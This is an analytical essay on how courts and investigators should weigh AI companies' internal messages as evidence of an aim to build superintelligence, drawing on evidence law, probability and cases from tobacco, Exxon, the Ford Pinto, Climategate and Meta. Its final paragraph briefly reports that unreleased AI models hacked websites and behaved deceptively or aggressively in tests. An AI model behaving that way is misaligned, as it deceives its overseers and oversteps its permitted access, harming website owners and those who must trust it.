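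The hearsay exemption most useful to a company's opponents covers an opposing party's own statements. Under *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article*, a statement is not hearsay if it is offered against the person or company that made, adopted or authorised it. The same applies to a statement an employee made about a matter within the scope of the job while still working for the company. Many older courts also required the employee to have authority to speak for the company. *Agent Admissions*, a chapter on this rule, gives the example of a lorry driver who hits a car and says he should not have been drinking. Those courts would have kept his words out of a case against his employer, but the modern rule lets them in. A junior engineer's message about her own project can therefore be used as evidence against an AI company even if she had no authority to speak for it.

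A party cannot use this exclusion to offer its own statements, according to teaching notes from Indiana University. Musk could use Brockman's notes against him, but Brockman needed another basis for admitting the lines that helped him. This is partly why exhibits tend to be more damaging to the people who wrote them than the full files are.

Another route is the exception for a speaker's present state of mind. A court may admit "I intend to move the cluster to self-improvement work next month" as evidence of what the writer intended at the time. It may not use this exception to admit "the board agreed last year that superintelligence was the goal" as proof that the board agreed, because the sentence is a statement of memory.

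Routine business records have their own exception, which applies if someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the event and the company regularly kept such records, unless something about the record looks untrustworthy. Logs of chip use and monthly budget reports would probably qualify, but late-night chat messages probably would not. The exception matters most when the developer is not a party. In the Google search case, for example, nobody could have treated OpenAI's strategy paper as Google's own statement.

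Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury hear any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Courts used to disagree about whether the missing part had to satisfy the hearsay rule, according to the drafters' explanation in a committee packet from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). Since 1 December 2023 the missing part has not had to satisfy it, as Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) records, and Rule 106 now also covers unrecorded speech. If a lawyer had stopped quoting Brockman's sentence about honesty before "just without him", OpenAI could have insisted that the jury hear those three words. It would have had more trouble introducing years of unrelated entries to show that Brockman often changed his mind, because the rule covers only what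 is needed to make the excerpt fair.

A judge who admits a message decides only that the jury may consider it. The opposing-party rule doesn't require the statement to be reliable or the speaker to have first-hand knowledge. So a jury can see both the signed budget for a new data centre and an engineer's guess about why her company wants it, even if she was repeating gossip.

### Four premises between the words and the aim

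Suppose a court has admitted a message in which someone at an AI company wrote, "We are going to build superintelligence." A reader who concludes from it that the company was trying to build superintelligence on a particular date is relying on four premises:

1. The author meant the words literally.
2. The words state a purpose, and not a fear, a forecast, a boast or an option.
3. The author could set the organisation's course.
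4. The purpose persisted to the date that matters.

Even an ordinary work message can mean something other than what it literally says. An engineer might spend a week getting a model to count the days between two dates and, when it finally works, post "Superintelligence achieved. Shipping Friday." Her colleagues reply with jokes. If a lawyer prints her message three years later without the replies, readers may not realize that she was joking.

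The engineer probably never thought anyone could misread her. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments and found that people overestimate how well they convey tone in writing. In some of the experiments, pairs of students emailed each other messages meant to sound sarcastic, serious, angry or sad, and the senders guessed how well the receivers had understood, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Missed Signals* (2006). The Chicago Maroon reported that people correctly told sarcasm from sincerity about 75 percent of the time in voice messages but only about 50 percent of the time in email, which is no better than guessing, and that the participants were unaware of their mistakes.

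Kruger and his colleagues blame the fact that writers "hear" the tone they intend and find it hard to set aside their own perspective. In another of their experiments, described by The Psychologist, people emailed a joke to others. Those who had just watched a video of someone performing it were more likely to overestimate how funny their readers would find it.

The 50 percent figure comes from students interpreting messages written to test tone, so it does not mean that people misread half of all emails. Most work emails are not sarcastic, and a judge can read the whole thread and hear from the author. But the judge reads the message years later, without knowing the team's jokes. The experiments give some reason to doubt both a lawyer who is certain that a line was serious and an author who testifies that everybody must have known it was not.

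Even a serious sentence may not state a purpose. Suppose a research director writes, "We could have a model that rewrites its own training code by June." If she adds "so the containment work has to be finished before then", she is expressing a fear. Adding "at the current rate" would make it a forecast, "tell that to your friends at the other lab" would make it a boast, and "or we could put the chips into the coding product" would make it an option. Only an ending such as "so I have moved forty people off the coding product to get there" clearly states a purpose. Much of the argument over Brockman's notes was about which of these he had written.

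A junior researcher might write to a teammate, "Everyone here knows the real goal is superintelligence," in the same week that executives refuse her team's request for chips and give them to the advertising product. Her message is good evidence of what she wanted or what her team believed, but weak evidence of the company's purpose. The legal scholar David McGowan has argued that what counts as a firm's intention will probably depend on whom one asks. The researcher could still be right, for instance if the chief executive had told her so, but then an investigator should look for what the chief executive said. The evidence rules do not help with this, because they admit an employee's words whether or not she has any say over the company's direction.

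Finally, a purpose can lapse. Suppose a company approves a plan in 2025 for a model that improves itself. In 2026 the project's leader resigns and the company reassigns the project's chips. A ban takes effect in 2027, and an inspector finds the plan a year later. The plan shows what the company wanted in 2025, when such work was legal. Under a new ban, the premise that the company still had this purpose would probably be the hardest to establish, because staff would have written most of the candid records before the ban, and any company could say it changed course when the law changed. The inspector would need evidence that the project continued, such as the same people working on the same code under a new project name. Spending after the ban would be better evidence than anything written before it.

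An investigator who is 80 percent confident of each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 percent confident that all four are true (0.8⁴). The company may still have the aim even if a premise is false, and other evidence may prove it, so the remaining 59 percent is not the probability that the company lacks the aim.

### How much a remark or a roadmap should count

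A document's value as evidence of an aim depends on how often similar documents turn up at companies without that aim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of one means the evidence does not help decide the question.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. An investigator who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that it has this aim at 30 percent. A loose remark about building superintelligence appears in the files of 80 percent of the companies with the aim and 40 percent of those without it, or 240 and 280 companies respectively. If the investigator finds such a remark in a company's files, the chance that it has the aim rises to 240 in 520, or 46 percent. The likelihood ratio is two (80 divided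 by 40).

A funded roadmap would be much stronger evidence. If 60 percent of the companies with the aim have one and 5 percent of the others do, then 180 companies have both the aim and a roadmap, and 35 have only the roadmap. The likelihood ratio is twelve, and the chance that a company with a roadmap has the aim rises to 84 percent.

In this example, companies with the aim are less likely to have a roadmap than to have made a loose remark, but the roadmap is better evidence because so few companies without the aim have one. If investors began to expect every AI company to fund a superintelligence roadmap, and 30 percent of companies without the aim produced one to please them, the roadmap's likelihood ratio would fall to two, the same as the remark's.

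Failing to find a roadmap is also evidence. On the original figures, an investigator who searches thoroughly and finds none should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 15 percent, but not to zero, because 40 percent of the companies with the aim have no roadmap.

The calculation for the remark also assumes that the investigator knows how common such remarks are in *whole archives*. Considering only how unusual the sentence is can be badly misleading when lawyers have searched a large archive for it. As a second illustration, suppose that one message in 50,000 contains a damning line at companies without the aim, and one in 5,000 does at companies with it. If a message picked at random turned out to be damning, it would have a likelihood ratio of ten, but lawyers search for damning messages rather than picking at random.

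An archive of 100,000 messages from a company without the aim would contain two damning lines on average, and there is an 86 percent chance that it would contain at least one. An archive of the same size from a company with the aim would almost certainly contain one. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one line is therefore only about 1.16, and the investigator's 30 percent should rise to just 33 percent. The smaller the archive, the more such a find is worth:

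| Messages searched | Chance of at least one damning line, without the aim | Chance with the aim | Likelihood ratio | A 30 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 9.2 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 86% | 4.8 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 86% | almost 100% | 1.16 | 33% |

The number of damning lines is much more informative than the fact that lawyers found one. Among 100,000 messages, a company with the aim would have about twenty such lines on average, and a company without it would have two. On these figures, finding eight or more would be evidence of the aim, and finding fewer would be evidence against it. If a complete search found only two, that would be strong evidence of innocence, although a jury shown them would be unlikely to see it that way.

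In real archives, damning lines come in clusters. One excitable employee might write fifteen of the twenty, and those fifteen would not be independent pieces of evidence. No one seems to have measured how often such lines occur at AI companies, so an investigator would have to guess the rates or compare several companies' archives. Still, a lawyer who presents a damning message should have to say how many messages the search covered and how many similar ones it found.

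### The antitrust dispute over hot documents

Antitrust lawyers have argued about internal documents for decades. They call a damaging one a "hot doc" and often use it to suggest that a large company was trying to crush its rivals unlawfully.

The best-known attack on the practice came from the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1989), in *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* Seven competitors of Rose Acre, a fast-growing Indiana egg producer, accused it of selling eggs too cheaply to drive them out of business. Their evidence of intent looked excellent. Rose Acre's president had told one of them, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." Its treasurer had testified that its production costs had nothing to do with its prices. The jury awarded the competitors $9.3 million, tripled by law, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and Easterbrook's court agreed.

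Easterbrook mainly argued that the threat did not distinguish lawful from unlawful conduct. Firms that compete hard want to take their rivals' business and are often pleased when the rivals suffer, and customers benefit from the low prices. In effect, he gave such threats a likelihood ratio close to one. He thought the treasurer's answer helped Rose Acre, because a firm in a competitive market has to accept the going price whatever its costs, while a predator would watch its costs closely to see how much it could afford to lose. Lawyers and jurors without training in economics could easily miss this.

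He preferred to ask whether Rose Acre could ever have raised prices enough to recover its losses. It could not, because it produced about 1 percent of the nation's eggs and other firms were expanding or entering the market, so "even the most vicious intent" would have been harmless to competition. He accepted that evidence of intent might help in rare cases, but thought that looking for those cases was too expensive and led to too many mistakes. His court therefore ruled that in predatory pricing cases under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, intent was neither a basis for liability nor grounds for inferring one. He reluctantly accepted that intent still counted under a separate law on price discrimination, because the Supreme Court had said so.

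Comanor and Frech (1993), in *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent*, agreed that juries might punish firms merely for competing hard, but thought Easterbrook's ruling went further than this argument did. Manne and Williamson (2005), in *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics*, extended the attack to business documents in general. They noted that managers write to win support for a project, take credit for successes or attract investors, so their words may not match economic reality. Damaging documents are so common, they argued, that they cannot distinguish bad firms from good ones. Citing Judge Richard Posner, they added that whether such evidence exists often depends on luck and on how well lawyers have advised the firm. A court that relies on it may punish careless firms more often than harmful ones.

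Manne and Williamson's central objection was that a firm's intentions are a poor guide to the economic effects of its conduct. They objected to using a statement of intention to prove that an act harmed competition. They did not dispute the long-accepted use of such statements in court as some evidence that the speaker later carried out the intention.

The law professor Marina Lao had defended such evidence in *Reclaiming a Role for Intent Evidence in Monopolization Analysis* (2004), arguing that nobody is likely to know the probable effects of a practice better than the firm engaging in it. Manne and Williamson replied that even the firm has limited ability to forecast those effects, and cited research suggesting that expertise has little to do with accurate forecasting.

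In *Reimagining Merger Analysis to Include Intent*, Lao (2022) answers that executives can be wrong but still know their markets better than judges do. She adds that luck and good legal advice affect evidence of intent in every area of law, and courts can allow for that when they decide how much weight to give it. She also suggests tests of whether a statement is credible. It should not conflict with substantial other evidence, and its author should have written it reasonably close to the time of the decision. It deserves more weight if other events support it, or if a careless remark would have been damaging in that setting. She applies these tests to Facebook executives' emails about buying Instagram and WhatsApp, the deals at the centre of *FTC v. Meta*.

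Her test about consequences for the speaker is especially useful for AI companies. A research chief who tells the finance department that a self-improving model needs 20,000 more chips expects someone to act on the request, and would later have to explain any joke or exaggeration. The same person can write almost anything to a friend at another company without consequence.

Drawing on behavioural economics, Stucke (2012) concludes in *Is Intent Relevant?* that intent is relevant, but less helpful for predicting anticompetitive effects than some courts and scholars assume. He thinks it matters more for deciding whether conduct is unfair and deserves punishment, because people rely on intent when they make those judgments. On that view, a statement of purpose could be important in sentencing a developer who broke a ban, even if it was weak evidence of how dangerous the developer's system was.

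Courts have mostly treated hot documents as supporting evidence. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favours stronger enforcement, describes a 2024 decision about Duke Energy, which held about 90 percent of a wholesale power market in the Carolinas. Duke had offered a customer a discount that a more efficient newcomer could not match. Duke's own planning document, with prices and dates, showed that it could charge more than its competitors once the discounted years were over, and the judges relied on that analysis when they sent the case to trial. Duke's employees had also written that the company needed the newcomer's "train to stop", but the judges said that this evidence only "bolsters" their conclusion. The planning document mattered more, as a funded roadmap would in a case about superintelligence.

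The institute wrote to support an appeal by the insurer CareFirst, which accuses Johnson & Johnson of buying a company for its patents in order to block cheaper versions of a drug. The trial judge ruled against CareFirst partly because evidence that Johnson & Johnson *knew* something did not prove that it *intended* to exclude rivals unlawfully. The institute thinks the judge asked the wrong question, because a completed monopoly has effects that a court can examine directly. But it accepts that a plaintiff must prove specific intent in a case of attempted monopolisation, where the harm may not have happened yet.

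A ban on superintelligence would be closer to an attempt case, so its enforcers could not follow Easterbrook's advice and look at the effects instead. The objection that firms forecast badly would also be much weaker, because a developer can be trying to build superintelligence while being wrong about when, or whether, it will succeed. The objection that everyone writes this way would still apply. If the staff of every leading AI company talk about superintelligence, enforcers will need evidence that distinguishes the companies trying to build it from those that only talk about it.

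## How internal documents have held up against other evidence

Outside AI, people have sometimes been able to check a damning internal document against other evidence, such as the company's later conduct, physical measurements or the rest of the file. The results varied widely in five famous cases, from tobacco, oil, cars, climate science and social media. Some documents meant roughly what their first readers thought. Readers of a Ford memo, however, mistook its subject, and the US government lost its case against Facebook's owner, Meta, even though it had probably read the chief executive's emails correctly.

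### Tobacco companies and doubt

In 1969 someone at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed advertisements about smoking and health, writing that "doubt is our product" because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Campaigners against smoking took this as a confession that the industry was deliberately confusing people about a danger it knew was real.

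The proposal alone is weak support for that reading. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* lists the author as unknown, and SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at who wrote it. The author was pitching a campaign and may have exaggerated what it could do. Someone who sincerely doubted the science might also have described controversy, as the proposal does, as a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health".

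Other documents make the innocent reading hard to defend. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces a July 1963 memo by Brown & Williamson's top lawyer about the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. Yeaman wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". In May 1972 Fred Panzer told the president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years with "a single strategy". SourceWatch quotes him as saying that this included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

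Panzer was pitching a new campaign too, so he had a reason to belittle the old one as a "holding strategy". But he had little reason to invent a strategy when writing to a man who would have known whether it existed. He also worked for the whole industry, since the cigarette companies funded the institute in proportion to their market shares, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

Researchers at first saw only a small part of the tobacco industry's files. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole some of those files. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of studies based on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former tobacco executive.

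The US government's racketeering suit against the tobacco industry tested the campaigners' reading against far more evidence. The parties exchanged millions of documents, according to Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, and 84 witnesses testified at a nine-month trial without a jury. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. She wrote that for 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", and that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The defendants she did not hold liable included one company, Liggett.

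The companies' conduct matched the documents from the start. In December 1953 the heads of almost all the major cigarette makers met at a New York hotel to discuss the growing scientific evidence against smoking, and they turned to public relations. Kessler could compare the companies' public statements after that with what their own scientists and lawyers were telling them. The sentence about doubt became famous because it is so blunt, but the government would have had nearly the same case without it.

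An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The judges doubted that a company's intent could be established by combining the states of mind of different employees. They did not have to decide this, because Kessler could infer that the executives who made or approved the false statements knew the truth. The same problem could arise at an AI company where one team knows what a system can do and another describes it to the public.

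### What Exxon knew about global warming

In 2015 journalists reported on internal memos showing that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Many readers concluded that the company had understood the danger and lied about it. ExxonMobil, formed by Exxon's 1999 merger with Mobil, accused the journalists of picking out misleading lines and invited people to read the documents for themselves.

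In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real, human-caused, serious and solvable, cast doubt on these points, or did both.

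The position taken on climate change depended heavily on the audience. Supran and Oreskes found that 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

The researchers counted every document in their set, so they could not build their case on a few damaging sentences. Outsiders could study only the internal papers that journalists had found or the company had released, so the set was not a random sample of the company's files. But the company had released some of these papers in its own defence, so the selection was not entirely biased against it.

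ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and its authors activists. Mulvey (2017) responded in *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has long criticised the company. An ExxonMobil executive, Vijay Swarup, later published a more specific objection. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and the study compared internal papers mainly from Exxon with advertisements largely from Mobil. This objection was serious because a difference between two companies' statements does not show that either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020) defended their conclusion in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, and argued in a companion paper that it held separately for Exxon, Mobil and the merged company.

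In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) used temperature records to check every available forecast of global warming that the company's scientists had documented between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, depending on the measure. On average the scientists had predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and their forecasts were at least as good as those of independent academic and government researchers. ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

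Supran said in a statement in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2023) that the company's own data contradicted its public claims, including its exaggeration of the uncertainties. The forecasts are strong evidence of what Exxon's scientists knew, and some of the work certainly reached its managers. They are much weaker evidence of what the managers were trying to achieve. A company might run doubtful advertisements to delay regulation, to reassure investors, or because its public relations staff never spoke to its scientists.

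A 1988 memo by an Exxon spokesman comes closer to showing purpose. He wrote that the company's position should be to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. He was evidently following the science, which makes it harder to blame a lack of communication. But he was describing what Exxon should say, and a reader still has to infer why.

In 2019 a New York judge rejected a claim that ExxonMobil had defrauded its shareholders. The state relied on internal documents in which the company used two figures for the future cost of carbon emissions, and argued that ExxonMobil had told investors about one while planning with the other. After a trial, the judge found that the figures served different purposes and that the state had not proved investors were misled. A company can know about a danger, and even mislead the public about it, without committing the specific fraud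 a prosecutor alleges.

### Ford's memo on burn deaths

The Pinto, a small, cheap car that Ford began selling in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised an internal Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. The memo put the benefit of a safety change at $49.5 million, for avoiding 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, and the cost at $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles. Readers concluded that Ford had decided to let Pinto owners burn because fixing the tank would cost more.

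In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo was actually about fuel leaks when cars roll over. Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, more than two years after the Pinto went on sale, for federal regulators who were considering a rule on such leaks, and the heading of the cost table refers to a rollover test. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in the United States in a year. The $200,000 per death was the regulators' estimate of the cost to society, not Ford's forecast of what it would pay the victims' families.

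The memo therefore could not have been a decision about the Pinto's tank. Federal investigators also counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, whereas *Mother Jones* had estimated at least 500. Years later, a writer at WardsAuto, a car-industry publication, retracted his version of the story after a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz's article.

The mistake about the memo does not clear Ford, because there was separate evidence about the Pinto. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, lists several accusations, including that the company rushed the car to market and that its own tests exposed problems with the rear of the prototype. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford in 1980. But in a civil case in California, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court there found evidence that Ford knew from crash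 tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and put off inexpensive improvements to save money.

So Ford may well have traded safety against cost when it designed the Pinto, even though it did not do so in this memo. An investigator would also be wrong to drop the accusation because the best-known evidence for it turned out not to support it.

### "Hide the decline"

In November 2009 someone released about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia, a British centre that compiles global temperature records. In the most notorious, sent in November 1999, Phil Jones, the unit's director, told colleagues that for a graph on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Many people took this to mean that temperatures were falling and that climate scientists had concealed it.

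Scientists use the density of tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were enough thermometers. The decline was in one set of these estimates, which fell after about 1960 while thermometers showed warming. Jones cut off those estimates at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings. "Mike" was Michael Mann, who had combined estimates and measurements in a paper in the journal *Nature*.

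The university commissioned an inquiry under Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) records rival explanations of the "trick". Steve McIntyre, a persistent critic of the unit, told the inquiry that the trick was simply "the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". Jones said he had written in haste for colleagues who knew the data, and that by "trick" he meant the best way of dealing with something.

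The inquiry could test the larger accusation, that the unit had faked global warming, without choosing between these accounts. Its members downloaded temperature readings directly from the original sources and worked out the trend themselves. They got much the same result as the unit, whichever weather stations they selected. They also found that scientists, including those at the unit, had openly discussed the tree-ring problem in published papers. They concluded that the "rigour and honesty" of the unit's scientists were not in doubt.

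Russell and colleagues did find the graph misleading, because neither the picture nor its caption explained that Jones had cut one series short and joined two kinds of data. They did not object to either step itself. Their finding bears less directly on the accusation that the email showed an *intent* to mislead, since a graph can mislead people without anyone meaning it to. The Independent reported that Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the inquiry, said there had been no such intent because the document explained the true position elsewhere.

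Another email by Jones looked even more like a plan. In 2004 he told Mann that he and a colleague would "somehow" keep two papers out of the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The final report cited both papers. Russell and colleagues examined how one of them was treated and found that Jones was part of a large team and could not have decided the text alone. They rejected the allegation that he had misused the process. The email may still show what Jones wanted when he wrote it, but it is not reliable evidence of what happened.

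The emails were much more reliable as evidence of secrecy. Several showed the scientists resisting requests for their data, which matched the unit's replies to information requests. The inquiry found a "consistent pattern" of failing to be properly open, as well as evidence that someone might have deleted emails to keep them from future requests. It criticized Jones for encouraging colleagues to delete emails (Associated Press, 2010).

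The inquiry had weaknesses. Russell and colleagues tried to examine the unit's full email archive but largely failed, because the archive was huge and the police were still investigating. They presumed that whoever released the emails had chosen them to support a particular view. In his report *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford argued that the inquiries were rushed and not independent enough of the people they investigated. That criticism has some force where the inquiry relied on the scientists' explanations, but much less on the temperature record, because anyone can repeat that check.

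### Facebook's purchase of Instagram

In 2008 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in an email that "it is better to buy than compete". The company, now called Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. The FTC (2021), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, linked both purchases to the view in Zuckerberg's email in its first complaint against the company. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2021) quotes the email in its opening paragraph and calls it a "maxim".

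The email is good publicity but limited evidence about Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, because Zuckerberg wrote it before either existed. Despite the email, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's first complaint in 2021 because the agency had not properly explained why it thought Facebook was a monopoly. He let the case proceed in 2022, after the agency added more detail.

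Zuckerberg's messages from 2012 are much better evidence. Boasberg quotes them at length in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). In February 2012 Zuckerberg told his finance chief that the aim of buying Instagram and similar companies would be partly to "neutralize a potential competitor" and partly to improve Facebook's own service. He explained that "what we're really buying is time". Less than an hour later he wrote again to say he had not meant to imply that they would buy companies to stop them competing. The second message may be a sincere correction or an attempt to repair the record.

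Facebook's conduct supports the first message. It paid double Instagram's most recent valuation, and Zuckerberg wanted to "scale back or cancel" Facebook's own camera app because of the purchase. Other staff had also written about losing to Instagram. Zuckerberg could speak for the company more fully than most executives can, because he controlled most of the voting shares and could not recall the board ever overruling him. He probably bought Instagram at least partly to remove a rival.

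Boasberg thought this evidence strong enough for a trial, but under the precedents he followed, a company's intent matters only so far as it helps a court understand the likely effect of its conduct. If Facebook reasonably saw Instagram as a threat, Instagram probably was one. He added that companies protecting a dominant position can overestimate threats, and that other evidence might show that a small rival could never have become a serious competitor.

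The FTC lost *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) after a six-week trial in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Boasberg ruled that the agency could obtain an order only against a present or imminent violation, so it had to prove that Meta was currently a monopoly. He found that it was not, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans were spending only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts, and he relied heavily on evidence of how people switched between apps, for instance during outages. He therefore did not have to decide why Zuckerberg had bought Instagram.

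Boasberg therefore did not find that the FTC had misread the emails, and he did not distrust internal documents in general. When Meta's executives testified that TikTok was a serious competitor, he found business documents "created outside litigation" more persuasive than their testimony. Those documents were recent, written by many people, and about the question he had to answer. But he called much of the FTC's evidence about how people use social media outdated, including Meta's statements and emails from 2018 or earlier.

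In January 2026 the FTC announced an appeal, which observers expected to be difficult, according to *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *Judge Boasberg’s Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law* still presents the internal documents as proof that Meta broke the law. The documents are good evidence of purpose, but purpose was not enough under the law as Boasberg applied it. They would count for much more under a law that prohibited buying a company in order to remove a competitor.

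### What separated sound readings from unsound ones

Readings of these documents tended to hold up when several people had written similar things over a long period, when someone with authority had approved them, when the organisation acted accordingly, and when investigators could see the rest of the file. The table applies these tests to one common reading from each case.

| Reading | Authors | Period | Decision-makers involved | Conduct | Access to files | Result |
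|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies set out to create doubt | Many, at several organisations | Decades | Yes | Matched | Very wide | Sound |
| Exxon knew its products would warm the planet | Many scientists | 1977–2003 | Managers received some of the work | Research matched; advertisements did not | Partial | Sound |
| Ford's memo was a decision about the Pinto's tank | A few staff | One memo | No sign of it | Design came first | Whole memo | Wrong |
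| Jones hid a fall in global temperatures | One | One email | Jones led the unit | Temperature data contradicted it | Small part | Wrong |
| Zuckerberg bought Instagram partly to remove a rival | Mainly one | Months | Yes | Matched | Wide | Probably sound, but did not decide the case |

Of these tests, conduct and outside data did the most to separate sound readings from unsound ones. Russell and colleagues could reject the worst accusation against Jones without seeing most of his emails, because thermometers around the world had recorded the temperatures. For the Pinto memo, a reader needed only its date and the date the car went on sale. A regulator would have no such outside record of a superintelligence that nobody had built yet, and would have to rely mainly on the company's conduct, as the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did.

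The number of authors matters less when one of them controls the company, as Zuckerberg did. Repetition is also weak evidence if people are copying one another. The tobacco documents are convincing partly because a lawyer, a lobbyist and an advertising writer, writing for different readers, described compatible parts of the same effort.

The context needed to interpret an internal document varies, and broader claims about an organisation's purpose require an investigator to see more of its files. A careful reading of the rest of Ford's memo would have been enough to correct the misreading of it. Jones's email made sense only alongside the published research on tree rings. In the tobacco case, the government needed millions of documents because it was trying to prove a common plan that had lasted half a century.

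These five cases cannot show how often people misread internal documents, so the two failures in the table do not imply a 40 percent error rate. The cases are not a random sample, because they became famous for shocking documents, high stakes or a mistake that someone later exposed. Thousands of other documents probably meant what they appeared to mean and attracted no attention, and other misreadings may never have come to light. The tests also come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes them look more reliable than they may be. To measure an error rate, researchers would have to choose cases without regard to their fame, record what readers concluded from the documents alone, and then compare those conclusions with the other evidence.

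## Powers to demand developers' internal records

As a private litigant, Musk could demand only records relevant to his own legal claims. A public authority can ask different questions and start much earlier, often without having to show that anyone has broken the law.

The leading American case on agency demands for company records is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later demanded detailed reports to check that they were obeying. The companies objected that this was a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC even assuming that it was. An agency may investigate on mere suspicion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is violating the law. The inquiry must still be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must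 be reasonably relevant.

The main obstacle to getting evidence of AI developers' aims is agencies' limited authority. No federal law yet forbids trying to build superintelligence, so an agency cannot investigate a company for trying. It has to investigate something else, such as misleading advertising, and ask for records relevant to that. If a ban made the developer's purpose part of the offence, roadmaps and board papers would become relevant.

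The main powers differ in what triggers them and in whether the public ever sees the results:

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Reach | Enforcement | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Possible breach of a law the FTC enforces | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Federal court order, then contempt | Confidential until the FTC uses the records in a case |
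| Section 6(b) order | FTC | No suspicion needed | Reports and answers about a company's business and management | Court order, daily fines | FTC may publish findings, without trade secrets |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors, through a grand jury | Possible federal crime | Documents and testimony | Contempt | Secret unless charges follow |
| State investigative subpoena | State attorneys general | Possible breach of state law | Usually documents, answers and testimony | State courts | Varies by state |
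| Congressional subpoena | House and Senate committees | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | Prosecution for contempt, or a civil suit | Committee may publish |
| Defense Production Act order | The president, usually through an agency | Information needed to administer the Act | Reports, records, inspections | Court order, fines, up to a year in prison | Confidential unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence |
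| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Checking compliance or investigating serious risks | Technical documents, further information, access to models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly confidential |

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC uses civil investigative demands, which journalists often call subpoenas, to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.

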